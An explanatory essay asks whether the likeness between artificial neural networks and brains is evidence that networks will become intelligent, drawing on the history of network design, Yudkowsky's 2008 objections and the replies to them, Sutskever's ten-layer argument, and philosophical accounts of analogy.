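# Does the resemblance between neural networks and brains show that they will become intelligent?

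## Artificial networks, brains and the claim that links them

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple units joined by connections, each with an adjustable number called a weight. Training sets the weights using examples, so programmers do not write down how the network should do its task. Such networks now recognise objects in photographs, translate text and produce the replies of chatbots such as ChatGPT. Their name and part of their design come from attempts in the 1940s and 1950s to describe the nervous system mathematically.

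Some people take that ancestry as a reason to expect intelligence from networks. They reason that brains produce intelligence and networks work like brains, so networks should get there too. In *AI and the Human Brain*, Hurt quotes an interviewee who says it is "no accident" that the most biologically inspired models have performed best. According to *The relationship between Biological and Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an essay that disputes the inference, people often cite a likeness to biology to suggest that a technology is more likely to succeed. Other critics have said that a network's unit resembles a nerve cell about as much as a ball bearing resembles a foot. Judging between the two sides requires some knowledge of networks and brains, and of what "resembles" covers.

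### Neurons and units

A neuron is a nerve cell that receives signals on branches called dendrites. When those signals excite it enough, it sends a brief electrical pulse, or spike, down a fibre called the axon. The axon ends in terminals that almost touch other neurons at junctions called synapses. There the spike releases molecules that cross the gap and make the next neuron more or less likely to fire. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025), the human brain has 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. A spike either happens or does not, but a neuron can signal an amount by how often it fires. For example, maggots have a neuron that fires more the further their bodies stretch.

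A unit keeps only a little of this. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function:

y = f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the inputs, which come from the data or from other units. The weights are w₁ to wₙ, the constant (the "bias") is b, the fixed function is f and the output is y. One common choice of f returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a unit has inputs of 1 and 0.5, weights of 0.8 and −0.6, and a bias of −0.2. The sum is 0.8 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.3, so the output is 0.3. If the second input rises to 2, the sum falls to −0.6 and the unit outputs zero.

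In the biological analogy, a weight stands for the strength of a synapse, and is positive if the synapse excites and negative if it inhibits. The bias acts as a firing threshold, so the weighted inputs in the example have to add up to more than 0.2 before the unit gives any output. The output stands for the rate of firing. Real cells are much more complex, as Stanford HAI's *The intertwined quest for understanding biological intelligence and creating artificial intelligence* (2018) points out. A network represents a synapse with one number, but the chemistry of a synapse in the hippocampus (a region that supports memory) involves hundreds of types of molecules.

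### Layers and training

Designers arrange units in layers. The first layer takes in the data, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Its outputs become the inputs of the second layer, and so on up to the last, whose outputs are the network's answer. A network that sorts photographs might have one unit in its last layer for each category. Without the function f, the layers would only multiply and add, and together they would be equivalent to a single layer, much as multiplying by 3 and then by 2 is the same as multiplying by 6.

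Training usually starts from random weights, so the network's first answers are useless. For each example, the training program measures the error, a number for how far the network's answer is from the right one. It then calculates how steeply the error would rise or fall if each weight increased slightly, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. This procedure is called gradient descent.

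If the unit above should have given 0.5 instead of 0.3, and the error is the square of the difference, then the error is 0.04. The slope of the error is −0.4 for the first weight, −0.2 for the second and −0.4 for the bias, so all three should go up. Raising each by a tenth of the size of its slope gives 0.84, −0.58 and −0.16. The unit now outputs 0.39, and the error drops to about 0.012. Training a large network repeats such steps many times, using a method called backpropagation to find the slopes for the weights in every layer. For a language model, the example is a stretch of text, and the right answer is the word or word fragment that comes next.

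### Where the likeness came from

The unit comes from a model of the neuron that is older than any working network. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, McCulloch and Pitts (1943) treated nervous activity as a form of logic. They assumed that a neuron either fires or does not, that it fires when a fixed number of its synapses are active within a short interval, and that one active inhibitory synapse is enough to prevent firing. They also assumed that the only significant delay occurs at synapses and that the wiring never changes. From these assumptions they proved that for any logical expression of a certain kind, some net behaves as the expression describes. To illustrate this, they designed a small net that reproduces an illusion in which a person feels a flash of warmth when something cold touches the skin for a moment.

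McCulloch and Pitts's model had no adjustable weights. They knew that learning alters real nervous systems, and they showed that a fixed net with loops could give the same results as a net whose synapses change. But they insisted that neither of them considered this formal equivalence "a factual explanation". So they already allowed, in the field's founding paper, that a net might compute what a brain computes but work differently. Their proof also shows what a net can do once somebody has found the right wiring, but not how a net would find that wiring on its own.

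The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that use strengthens the pathways in the brain. *The Perceptron* (Rosenblatt, 1958) drew on Hebb to describe a "hypothetical nervous system, or machine". In the perceptron, sensory points send signals through largely random connections to a set of association units. Each unit fires when its summed input reaches a threshold, and its "value", the strength of the signals it sends on, grows with activity. A response that has followed a stimulus once therefore follows it more readily the next time.

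Rosenblatt thought the analogy with biology should be obvious to his readers, and he offered the perceptron as a theory of memory in the brain as much as a design for a machine. He also acknowledged its limits. A perceptron could learn to name an object's colour if the object was on the left and its shape if it was on the right. But a request like "Name the object left of the square" was generally too hard for it, because it requires recognising a relationship. Rosenblatt concluded that this needed some system "more advanced in principle", so even he did not think neuron-like units were enough to produce human thought.

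A second line of borrowing began with research on the visual cortex. In 1958 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were recording from single neurons in cats, but the neurons had not responded to spots of light and dark. *The life of the cortical column* recounts how, hours into one session, a cell began to fire rapidly as they slid a black dot into their instrument. They went on to distinguish two kinds of cell, which Lindsay (2020) describes in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*. Simple cells respond to a bar of light or dark at a particular angle and place. Complex cells also respond best to a particular angle but still respond when the bar shifts position, and Hubel and Wiesel inferred that each one probably collects the signals of several simple cells.

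Fukushima's *Neocognitron* (1980) turned this arrangement into a working network. Its "S-cells" are artificial units that each respond to one small pattern in one place, and the network repeats the same weights at every place in the image. A "C-cell" responds if any of a group of neighbouring S-cells responds, so the pattern can move a little without changing the C-cell's output. Stacking several stages of S-cells and C-cells produces units that respond to whole shapes anywhere in the image.

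Fukushima deliberately copied Hubel and Wiesel's hierarchy, but rather freely. He acknowledged that experiments had already contradicted its original form, but kept it as an account of the main flow of information and extended it to higher stages they had not described. He also conceded that nobody knew whether real synapses keep the same pattern of weights across positions, as his network required.

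The neocognitron learned without a teacher, by strengthening the inputs of the units that responded most. In 1989 LeCun and colleagues kept the layers but trained them with backpropagation, as *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013) records. The resulting network could classify handwritten digits. Networks of this type are called convolutional. They attracted wide attention in 2012, when AlexNet, an eight-layer one, did far better than earlier programs at sorting photographs into a thousand categories.

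Lindsay reads AlexNet's success as showing that the features neuroscientists had found in the visual system could support vision, given suitable learning algorithms and data. That is a fair reading, but the condition about algorithms and data is important. AlexNet's success was due partly to a layout taken from the cortex and partly to backpropagation, a training method that, as Quanta Magazine notes, did not come directly from neuroscience. According to Lindsay, the people who built convolutional networks for computer vision in the following years pursued benchmark scores rather than agreement with biology.

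The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was developed for machine translation and not derived from the brain. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it and argued that it translated better than its rivals and took less time to train. Its central operation, attention, computes how strongly each word in a passage relates to each of the others. Stanford HAI lists human attention among the inspirations for attention in networks generally, but The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* objects that the transformer's version is not what most cognitive neuroscientists mean by the word. An ordinary layer multiplies activity by stored weights, whereas attention multiplies one set of activities by another, which neurons could do only awkwardly. A transformer still consists of units and weights trained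 by gradient descent, but it shares little with the perceptron beyond that general scheme.

### Five meanings of "resembles the brain"

Cronin (2014), in *It works like the brain. So?*, remarked that a system can be like the brain in many ways, of which only a fraction will prove important. At least five kinds of resemblance need separating. The first is between units and neurons, since both combine many incoming signals and pass on a result. The second is in the wiring, such as the stages that convolutional networks take from the visual cortex. The third is in how they learn, which is distinct from wiring because two networks with much the same layout can set their weights by different rules, as Fukushima's and LeCun's did. The fourth is in internal activity. When a network processes an image or a sentence, the patterns across its units may or may not correspond to the patterns across the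 neurons of a person or an animal given the same input. The fifth is in scale, often measured by comparing the number of weights with the number of synapses, which requires an assumption about how many weights count as equivalent to one synapse.

A network can be close to the brain in one of these respects and far from it in another. Whittington, Warren and Behrens (2021), in *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation*, describe the transformer as "developed without the brain in mind". Yet when they changed how it encodes position, so that each step's encoding depends on the previous one, it reproduced the firing patterns of place cells and grid cells, which are neurons in and around the hippocampus. Place cells fire when an animal is in a certain spot, and grid cells fire when it is at any of the points of a regular grid across its surroundings.

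It also matters whether the designer built a resemblance into the network or the network learned it, meaning that it appeared through training without anyone having designed it in. Lindsay argues that convolutional networks' stages and growing receptive fields (the area of the image to which a unit responds) cannot confirm that the networks are good models of vision, because engineers built those features in. She looks instead for further matches that nobody engineered. *The relationship between Biological and Artificial Intelligence* makes the same objection to a report that networks and human brains both process images through a hierarchy of patterns, attributing the match to a decision by the network's designers. Some cases fall in between. The transformer's operation produced the place-cell and grid-cell patterns, but Whittington and colleagues had chosen the position encoding, and they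 showed that the modified network is closely related to existing neuroscience models of the hippocampus.

### Intelligence, and two forms of the question

Intelligence here means competence across a wide range of cognitive tasks, including new ones. *AI versus the human brain* (Stone, 2024) similarly describes artificial general intelligence as the capacity to tackle many kinds of task beyond the one a system was trained on. The 2019 essay instead defines intelligence as a mainly human ability to do what is hard for computers and animals. On that definition, a task stops counting as soon as it becomes easy for computers, so the definition is a poor test of whether networks will become intelligent.

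Consciousness is a different question from intelligence, because it concerns whether a system has any experience, not what it can do. The Transmitter holds that intelligence does not require a brain, but argues that several leading theories of consciousness seem to rule out sentience in conventional digital computers.

The claim that a likeness to the brain is evidence of intelligence comes in two forms. The first is that this likeness was a good reason to expect more of networks in 1958 and for decades afterwards, when they could do very little. Their later success does not settle whether this is true, since people can reach a true conclusion by a bad argument. It depends on how much, if at all, the likeness should have raised someone's estimate of the chance of success before the outcome was known.

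The second form concerns abilities that networks still lack. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026), for example, compares the transformer to the hippocampus in function, not anatomy, and concludes that attention alone will not supply what other parts of the brain contribute, such as working memory and combining information from different senses. Someone else might see the units and adjustable connections in the same network and expect the missing abilities to follow with time. Both predict the future of networks by comparing them with the brain. Unlike Rosenblatt's readers, though, they also have direct measurements of what large networks can do and how that changes with size and training. It is an open question how much a comparison with the brain adds to these measurements.

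## The argument that resemblance is no evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on artificial intelligence, argued in 2008 that a neural network's resemblance to the brain is not a good reason to expect it to be intelligent. He made the case in two blog posts, *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* in June and *Failure By Analogy* in November. The ball bearing and the foot come from the June post. Both posts were part of a long-running argument with the economist Robin Hanson about how to forecast the arrival of machine minds, which Hanson compared to earlier jumps in economic growth such as farming and industry. Yudkowsky distrusted forecasts based on similarity, and he used neural networks to show how they go wrong.

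### Three objections

Yudkowsky imagined a designer who boasts that his AI uses a highly parallel neural network, "just like the human brain". He objected first that the network's units resemble neurons only as much as a ball bearing resembles a foot. He didn't explain the comparison, but he fairly clearly meant that units and neurons have at most a very general role in common, just as ball bearings and feet both help a body move over the ground but differ in structure and mechanism. In November he named a more specific target, networks trained by backpropagation whose units use an S-shaped function. He wrote that all these networks shared with biology was "the spiderwebby look".

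The comparison with ball bearings and feet understates the resemblance in one respect, because units descend from McCulloch and Pitts's model of the neuron and still add up weighted inputs, while the ball bearing was not designed as a simplified foot. How closely units resemble real neurons has to be measured. But even if the comparison were exact, it would not show that networks cannot do what brains do, since a cart that runs on ball bearings can cross the ground faster than a person on foot.

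Yudkowsky's second objection was that earthworms also have neurons but are not as clever as people. In November he asked why anyone should compare a network with a human brain and not with a worm's. The objection shows that having neurons is not enough for human-level intelligence, though only a comparison of many species could show whether neurons contribute to it. Anyone who compares a network with a human brain has also made an unstated choice, picking from all the animals with neurons the one that gives the answer they hope for.

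If neurons do not account for the difference between people and worms, something else must. Yudkowsky suggested that brains might perform well because of how natural selection shaped them, not because of what they are made of. Evolution works by small changes and cannot redesign many parts at once, so it can get stuck with a poor building material. For example, weak forces hold proteins together, while much stronger bonds hold silicon together, and nobody thinks brains work well because those forces are weak. Neurons might likewise just be the material evolution had available, and an ordinary computer processor might do some of the same work better.

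He offered this as a possibility, without evidence. Earthworms' ancestors underwent natural selection for as long as ours did, so the relevant factor would have to be selection for intelligence in particular. The suggestion could also help the other side, because a trained network's weights are the product of many small improvements. If brains owe their abilities to a long process of this kind, networks may share something important with them. Yudkowsky has since stressed how much evolution and network training differ. In a later debate with the writer Scott Alexander, mainly about human values, he said that evolution searched among compact recipes for wiring a brain, whereas gradient descent adjusts much larger networks.

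The objection Yudkowsky considered most important was that copying one feature of a thing does not reproduce its other features. He compared the designer's hope to sympathetic magic, in which people pour water on the ground to make it rain, and called it "science by voodoo doll". Lead coated with lemon glaze may be as yellow as gold, but it is still lead, and a computer built in the shape of a person will not get up and walk. Two things that share one property need not share another, so a designer who assumes they must has no grounds for complaint when the network fails to think.

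### Explaining a design without mentioning a brain

Yudkowsky recommended asking how a thing works inside, not what it looks like. The beads of solder on a circuit board look slightly like the beads of an abacus, and both devices can add. But the circuit adds because its designer understood addition well enough to prove that the transistors would perform it, and it would add just as well if no abacus had ever existed. If it gives 5 for 2 + 2, the designer can look for the mistake. Someone who connects many units and gets a result that isn't intelligent has no such mistake to look for, because they never had a chain of reasoning from the design to intelligence.

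Yudkowsky made the same point about aircraft. Some inventors built machines that flapped their wings because birds do, and the machines did not fly. The Wright brothers looked at birds too, but he was "fairly confident" that their final calculations did not mention them. They could have explained to someone who had never seen a bird that their aeroplane stays up because its wings push air downwards as it moves forward.

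Yudkowsky drew from these cases a test for anyone building a network. The builder must explain to a listener who has never heard of a brain how the algorithm will produce intelligence, and must define "intelligence" without pointing to a human. He applied the test to people who count the signals crossing the brain's synapses each second, buy a computer that performs as many operations per second (his figure was 10¹⁷), and expect intelligence to emerge. Without referring to the brain, they could not justify that number, or even say why computing power should matter.

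The test's demand for a definition is easier to meet than Yudkowsky implied, since intelligence can be defined as broad competence without mentioning humans or brains. The demand for a mechanism was hard to meet in 2008, and one reader asked whether anyone then working on AI could do so. Today's language models allow a partial answer. Training reduces their error in predicting text on a huge range of subjects, and competence in those subjects helps them predict it. A participant in an online discussion some fifteen years later gave roughly this explanation, and added that the same network trained on chess instead would not have become competent in many fields. This explanation is much weaker than the circuit designer's proof because it does not specify what procedures the network will learn, but it gives a reason, independent of any resemblance to the brain, to expect broad ability.

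People can also fail the test and still succeed. The Montgolfier brothers believed that smoke, not heat, lifted their balloons, but the balloons flew. A critic in the later discussion cited them to argue that people can use observation and experiment to build things that work, without a correct theory. Yudkowsky set a much stricter rule in a companion post, *Failure By Affective Analogy* (2008), where he wrote that if you know your AI design will work, "then it might work", and that if you don't know, it won't. A reader of *[SEQ RERUN] Failure By Affective Analogy*, a 2012 repost, pointed out that completing a proof does not change the design. The reader took Yudkowsky to mean that designs nobody understands have a negligible chance of working. On that reading, the rule is a claim about how rarely such designs work, which has to be checked by trying some. The Montgolfiers' balloons are evidence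 against a similar rule for flight.

### Replies from 2008

Hanson answered the June post in its comments. He wrote that a similarity may look superficial to one person but causal to another who understands abstractions the first does not. Another reader argued that similarities often come from similar causes, so a shared cause is a reasonable first guess unless something indicates that the causes differ. That reader thought Yudkowsky's examples all contained such an indication. The alchemist, for example, knows that the yellow came from the glaze.

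Hanson developed his reply in *Abstraction, Not Analogy* (2008), where he argued that a feature is superficial only if it is irrelevant to the question being asked. The energy a hammer delivers depends on its length, the mass of its head and the energy lost in recoil, but not on its colour. Whether it would look good on a wall depends on its colour and texture. Comparing a hammer with a mask because their colours match is therefore sensible when choosing a decoration, but a mistake when estimating how hard the hammer would be to carry.

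Yudkowsky replied in *Whence Your Abstractions?* (2008) that people's ideas about what is relevant have to come from somewhere. He distinguished grouping things because they look alike from grouping them because one understands what they do. Someone can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates because it has killed other people, but someone who knows from chemistry that a substance in it disrupts the junctions between nerve and muscle can predict this without ever having seen a poisoning. He argued that Hanson's hammer examples already depended on understanding what things do. Hanson had said that how hard a hammer is to carry depends on its volume and mass, but a thin pin ten feet long has little of either and is still a nuisance to carry. People see at once that shape matters too, because they picture carrying the object.

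Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed less on this than their tone suggests. Both accepted that a comparison is only as good as the reasons for thinking that the compared features matter. The comparison between networks and brains therefore depends on whether anyone had reason to think that many simple units with adjustable connections are part of what makes a brain intelligent. Yudkowsky guessed that they are not when he described neurons as a mere building material. Neither this guess nor Hanson's general defence of abstractions settles the question. Hanson was not defending networks, as his own interest was in economic growth.

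Another reply to the June post appealed to Occam's razor, the principle that simpler hypotheses deserve more credence, other things being equal. Suppose that X and Y share property A, and that X also has property B. One reader argued that "both have A and B" is a simpler description than "both have A, but only X has B", so the shared property is evidence that Y has B. An example in the comments extended this to a hundred properties. If X has all of them and Y is known to have the first, then "Y has them all" takes fewer words than listing an arbitrary subset, and so should be more probable than Y having just that subset.

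Critics answered that "Y has only the first" is just as short, and that Y can differ from X in a vast number of ways. With 99 properties unknown, there are 2⁹⁹ possible combinations, or about 6 × 10²⁹. Even if a complete match were a trillion times more probable than any other single combination, and the others were equally probable, its probability would be about 2 in a billion billion. The defender of the argument conceded that X and Y are therefore more likely to differ in at least one property than to be identical.

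That concession doesn't refute the original claim, which was about one further property, not all of them. The earthworm example is a stronger objection. A neural network shares connected, neuron-like parts with a human brain, which is intelligent, and with an earthworm's brain, which is not. It is equally simple to infer that the network is intelligent like the human brain or unintelligent like the earthworm's, but both can't be true. So simplicity alone gives no reason to prefer either comparison without some further reason to think the network is more like one brain than the other.

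Some readers accused Yudkowsky of attacking a straw man. One asked where the researchers were who thought that enough badly simulated neurons would produce human-like intelligence, and described two kinds of work that did not assume this. Many people used simulated neurons as building blocks to find out which problems they could solve. The Blue Brain project was trying to simulate a brain accurately, beginning with a handful of neurons and checking each stage against living tissue. According to this reader, its model neurons could reproduce a real neuron's responses with several compartments for incoming signals and a handful of ion channels (the pores that carry electric current in and out of a cell). If so, the ball-bearing image does not apply to every artificial neuron.

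Yudkowsky answered by naming Artificial Development, a project that he said had received millions of dollars while making such claims in the early 2000s. He added that, as far as he understood the history, such thinking had been popular in the 1980s. The critic accepted the answer, and Yudkowsky said he respected both researchers who knew the limits of gradient descent and those who modelled neurons in order to understand them. His example shows that some people held the view he attacked, but not that the view was typical or the best case for networks. Even Rosenblatt, who built the perceptron as a theory of the brain, had concluded that the perceptron needed something more before it could handle relationships.

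### No guarantee and no evidence

Yudkowsky's examples show that a resemblance does not guarantee intelligence. Flapping machines resembled birds but did not fly, so a thing can have one feature of its model and lack the rest. The claim that resemblance is no evidence is stronger. It means that things resembling a brain are no more likely to be intelligent than things that do not. A list of failures cannot show this, because it leaves out successful designs that resembled their models and does not count the failures among designs without such a resemblance.

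The encyclopedia entry *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* describes arguments from analogy as generally inductive, meaning that they support their conclusions to varying degrees without making them certain. Yudkowsky often judged them by a higher standard. He proposed asking how shocked one could justifiably be if an argument's conclusion turned out to be false. Shock would be justified if Mercury turned up in the orbit of Mars after centuries of observation and precise confirmation of the theory, but not if house prices fell after twenty years without a fall. This is a good test for near-certainty. But a forecast of a 70 per cent chance of rain also fails it, since a dry day would be no great shock, and the forecast is still useful to someone deciding whether to take an umbrella.

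He is right that aeroplanes would fly even if birds had never existed, so birds are no part of the explanation of how an aeroplane stays up. But a thing can be evidence for an outcome without helping to cause it. A falling barometer is a reason to expect a storm, though it does not cause one. Similarly, the brain could still be evidence of what networks might do, even though networks do not get their abilities from its example.

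The posts are often more moderate than their slogans. Yudkowsky wrote that analogies sometimes work, but are less likely to when the things compared are complex and dissimilar, when success requires narrow conditions, and when the person comparing them understands little of the mechanism. Someone who has crossed a river on a fallen log can reasonably expect another log to work, but can't build a toaster oven by the same reasoning. He also thought analogies worked well in mathematics, where they suggest ideas that mathematicians can then prove. Several readers agreed that analogies are good for generating guesses, and one saw no reason to limit this to mathematics, provided that people test the guesses. MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, likewise passed on a summary according to which such reasoning works only for things that are especially similar "on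 a deep level". Together, these views imply that the resemblance between networks and brains was very weak evidence for a very ambitious conclusion, which is easier to defend than the claim that it was no evidence.

### How similar would a network have to be?

One sentence in the June post goes further. Yudkowsky wrote that one cannot build a neural network and expect it to think, and the only exception he allowed was a network that resembled human brains as closely as they resemble one another. He may have meant that we can't infer that a network will think from its resemblance to a brain unless the resemblance is that close. Or he may have meant that no network will think unless it is that close to a human brain.

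Read as a condition on success, the sentence conflicts with Yudkowsky's own examples. An aeroplane flies although it is much less like a bird than birds are like each other, and a chip adds although it is nothing like an abacus. In December 2008 he also accepted that natural selection could produce an artificial intelligence, which would not require copying a human brain. Read as a condition on the inference, the sentence fits the rest of the post better, but it is too strict. In November he supported a similar standard with the example of two computations that have the same rules and data. They must give the same output, but if one bit of the input changes, the outputs need have nothing in common. Human brains differ from one another by far more than the equivalent of one bit, yet nearly all of them produce intelligence. So the machinery can differ in many ways and still produce intelligence,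 but which differences matter is an open question.

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner criticized the stronger reading in the discussion about fifteen years later. He restated the argument with birds in place of brains. In his version, flight depends on many factors, and copying one of them will not bring the rest, so anything that flies must be as similar to a bird as birds are to each other. The last step is invalid because one design having a property does not imply that every other design with that property must be similar to it. Turner was mainly concerned with Yudkowsky's later arguments about whether an AI could acquire human-like values, which he thought relied on the same step.

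Other participants defended Yudkowsky. One replied that Yudkowsky had made Turner's point himself, with the example of the aeroplane. Another thought the comparison with birds was unfair, because the argument about values concerned minds that want what humans want, and the proper parallel would be a machine that flies *as birds do*, which an aeroplane does not. The distinction is useful because close similarity may well be necessary to reproduce the particular way a brain does something. But intelligence in the sense of competence is more like flight than like flying as birds do, because it concerns which tasks a system can perform, not how it performs them. Turner's objection therefore holds against anyone who rejects networks because their units are too unlike neurons.

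## When a resemblance does count as evidence

Turner's objection removes one reason for dismissing networks, but it is not a reason to expect them to become intelligent. The better arguments for expecting this are based on a particular fact about the brain and what it implies for networks, rather than on a general likeness.

### The existence proof

People are intelligent, and biological evidence suggests that their intelligence comes from neurons signalling to one another. So at least one network of neurons is enough for intelligence. This argument is an existence proof, the mathematical term for a proof that something exists, even if it doesn't show how to find it.

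In a 2020 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Ilya Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet and later co-founded OpenAI, described both the appeal of the argument and the gap in it. He imagined a newcomer reading the field's earliest papers and learning that neural networks were a great idea because the brain is a neural network, and that it should probably be possible to train them, "but how?"

The argument refutes the claim that slow, noisy cells could never produce intelligence, however many there were and however they were connected. But it is about neurons, and because people use the word "network" for both brains and programs, it is easy to miss the step from neurons to units. The brain also proves that some arrangement of water, fat and protein can think, but nobody expects a mixture of those ingredients to think just because the brain does.

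So the existence proof leaves open whether simpler units are enough. McCulloch and Pitts's theorem implies that some net of very simple units could match the brain, if logic can express what the brain does. But that net might need far more units than anyone could build. If it takes a thousand units to do what one neuron does, a network that matches the brain needs a thousand times as many units as the brain has neurons.

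The proof also doesn't show whether training can find the right weights. The brain got its connections from evolution and then years of growth and experience, and neither process is the same as running backpropagation on a set of examples. A network could have enough units of the right kind for some setting of its weights to make it intelligent, but training might never come near that setting.

### Ten layers in a tenth of a second

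Sutskever's own argument was more definite and concerned a narrower ability. He told his interviewer that he arrived at it in about 2010 or 2011, partly from the fact that neurons are slow. A neuron fires perhaps ten times in 100 milliseconds, yet people can recognise an object in that time. Recognition can therefore take only about ten steps in sequence, although a great many neurons can work in parallel at each step. A layer of units in a neural network also carries out one step, with its units working in parallel. If a unit does roughly what a neuron does, then some network of about ten layers, with enough units in each, can recognise objects as people do.

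The other fact was that James Martens had trained a ten-layer network in 2010. He used a new method of adjusting the weights, without the separate preliminary training that others had relied on. Sutskever concluded that a good ten-layer network existed and that training could find it. He therefore argued that a very large network trained on many labelled examples "must succeed".

That conclusion depends on several premises. One is the timing, which is approximate. It only has to be accurate enough to show that the number of steps is in the tens, not the millions. If a neuron took 5 milliseconds per step instead of 10, the argument would require twenty layers instead of ten, which is a small change for an engineer.

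The brain also has backward connections, whereas signals in a simple layered network travel only forward. This difference matters less than it might seem, because running a network with loops for ten steps gives the same result as running ten layers with identical weights. Each layer represents the whole looped network at one step.

The timing limits the number of layers but not the number of units in each. Sutskever said his main doubt had been whether anyone had enough computing power to train a big enough network. He stopped worrying when Alex Krizhevsky, his AlexNet co-author, wrote very fast programs for training convolutional networks.

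Sutskever was guessing that units are sufficiently like neurons, and he said so. He said that analogies with the brain had worked in very few cases, such as Fukushima's and LeCun's convolutional networks. He still thought that a unit, viewed loosely, was probably not so different from a neuron, and he proceeded on that assumption. If he was wrong, the network would need proportionally more layers. For example, if it took five layers of units to imitate one neuron, ten rounds of firing would require fifty layers.

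The premise that a network can be trained combines three claims. The training method must reach a low error, there must be enough examples, and the network must do well on pictures it has not seen, not merely memorise the ones it has. Martens's result mainly supports the first claim, since it showed that depth alone did not prevent training. For the third, Sutskever relied on a theory that a network with more examples than weights will not merely memorise them. He said in 2020 that researchers now know this theory to be very incomplete, because networks with more weights than examples can also do well on new pictures. His condition was stricter than necessary, so the mistake did not undermine his conclusion.

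This argument does better than most on Yudkowsky's test because it makes sense to someone who has never heard of a brain. If they learn that a device made of slow parts recognises objects after about ten rounds of signals, they can work out that ten layers of comparable parts could do the same. They can also see what would make the inference fail. The argument uses the brain to measure how many steps the task takes.

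The measurement covers only quick tasks. According to *The Future of AI* (2024), a blog post about a talk Sutskever gave that December, he had stated a broader version in 2014, the "Deep Learning Hypothesis", which held that a large network with ten layers could do anything a person can do in a fraction of a second. Many tasks that call for intelligence take much longer. At a hundred firings a second, an hour of thought allows 360,000 steps, so the argument gives no reason to think that ten layers could plan a bridge or find a proof. A network can take more steps if a program runs it repeatedly and feeds its output back in, as happens each time a language model adds a word fragment to its reply. But then training has to produce weights that work over a long chain of steps, and a ten-layer network trained on photographs is little evidence that it can.

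### The hundred-step rule

Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard counted the brain's steps before Sutskever did, in a 1982 paper that also helped to name connectionism, the study of intelligence using networks of simple units. *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks* (Feldman, Fanty and colleagues, 1987) sets out the arithmetic. People can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second. A neuron needs a few milliseconds for each operation, so the brain does these things in about a hundred steps. The best AI programs of the time took millions of steps and were much less general.

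Feldman and colleagues used this "hundred-step rule" to exclude any explanation in which the brain does something in half a second by running a long program one instruction at a time. Rumelhart, in *The Architecture of Mind*, added that the parts of a computer are about a million times faster than neurons. He concluded that the brain must make up for its slowness by using very many neurons at once.

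The number of neurons sets limits in the same way. Feldman and colleagues put the number of relevant cells in the retina at more than a million. A scheme for seeing lines that used a separate unit for every pair of points on the retina would need about 500 billion units for a million points. That is several times the number of neurons in the brain, so the brain cannot be using this scheme, however well it might work in theory.

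Sutskever turned a rule for excluding theories into a prediction that a machine would work, which needs more support. Feldman and colleagues needed only the timing of neurons and of people's answers to exclude the long serial program. To predict that a ten-layer network would succeed, Sutskever also had to assume that a unit can replace a neuron and that training can find the weights. Feldman and colleagues had not made the second assumption, since they treated learning as a way to improve networks that people had designed, "not as a replacement for analysis and design".

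Critics of the rule have mostly attacked a different conclusion, that the mind must be a connectionist network and cannot work by manipulating symbols as ordinary programs do. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn replied, in a passage that Chater and Oaksford quote, that the rule excludes only the "absurd" hypothesis that the brain runs symbolic programs the way an electronic computer does. The philosophy department of the University of Hong Kong notes that a symbolic system could also do many things in parallel. These objections don't undermine Sutskever's argument, because he only needed networks to be sufficient for the task, even if other systems could do it too.

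The Hong Kong page makes a second objection that does affect his argument. The number of steps in a process depends on what counts as a step. Someone who clicks a button to print a document has taken one step, but the computer then has to print every letter. If a neuron does something complicated between one spike and the next, ten firings may involve much more computation than ten layers of units can perform. The ten-layer argument can therefore be no stronger than the evidence on how much a single neuron does.

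### What an analogy needs

Both arguments draw conclusions about networks from brains, and philosophers have worked out conditions under which this is reasonable. *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* describes an influential account that the philosopher of science Mary Hesse published in 1966, building on work by the economist John Maynard Keynes. Hesse listed the features of the thing that people know more about in one column and the corresponding features of the thing they want to learn about in another. The *positive analogy* consists of the features that both are known to have. The *negative analogy* consists of the known differences. The *neutral analogy* consists of features of the first thing that the second may or may not have. To argue by analogy is to propose that the second thing has a feature from the neutral analogy.

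For brains and networks, the columns might have looked like this in 2010:

| | Brain | Large trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Positive analogy | Many neurons, each combining many signals | Many units, each combining many signals |
| Positive analogy | Learning changes the connections | Training changes the weights |
| Negative analogy | Neurons send spikes | Units send numbers |
| Negative analogy | A synapse has complex chemistry | A weight is a single number |
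| Neutral analogy | Recognises everyday objects in a tenth of a second | Not yet known |
| Neutral analogy | Competent across a wide range of tasks | Not yet known |

The philosopher John Stuart Mill held that every resemblance makes the conclusion somewhat more probable, unless people know the resemblance to be irrelevant. Because of this exception, counting resemblances is not enough. Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", applied to swans, obeys the same logical rules as "has the same length as", applied to lines. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but this is no reason to expect lines of the same length to do so.

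An additional resemblance can weaken an argument. Biologists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, so it resembled those lakes less than it does today. But cold makes life harder, so early Mars is a better place to expect it. Similarly, an engineer could make a network more like a brain by slowing its units to a hundred operations a second, but nobody would think this made it more likely to become intelligent.

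Hesse's remedy was to require that, in the thing people already know about, the shared features be causally connected to the feature they want to infer. This is a good rule but slightly too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve features that lightning shared with the electricity in his laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its ability to melt metals. He predicted that lightning would also be attracted to pointed metal, as the laboratory electricity was. He knew of no causal connection between the twelve features and this attraction, only that they occurred together in the laboratory, but his prediction was still sensible.

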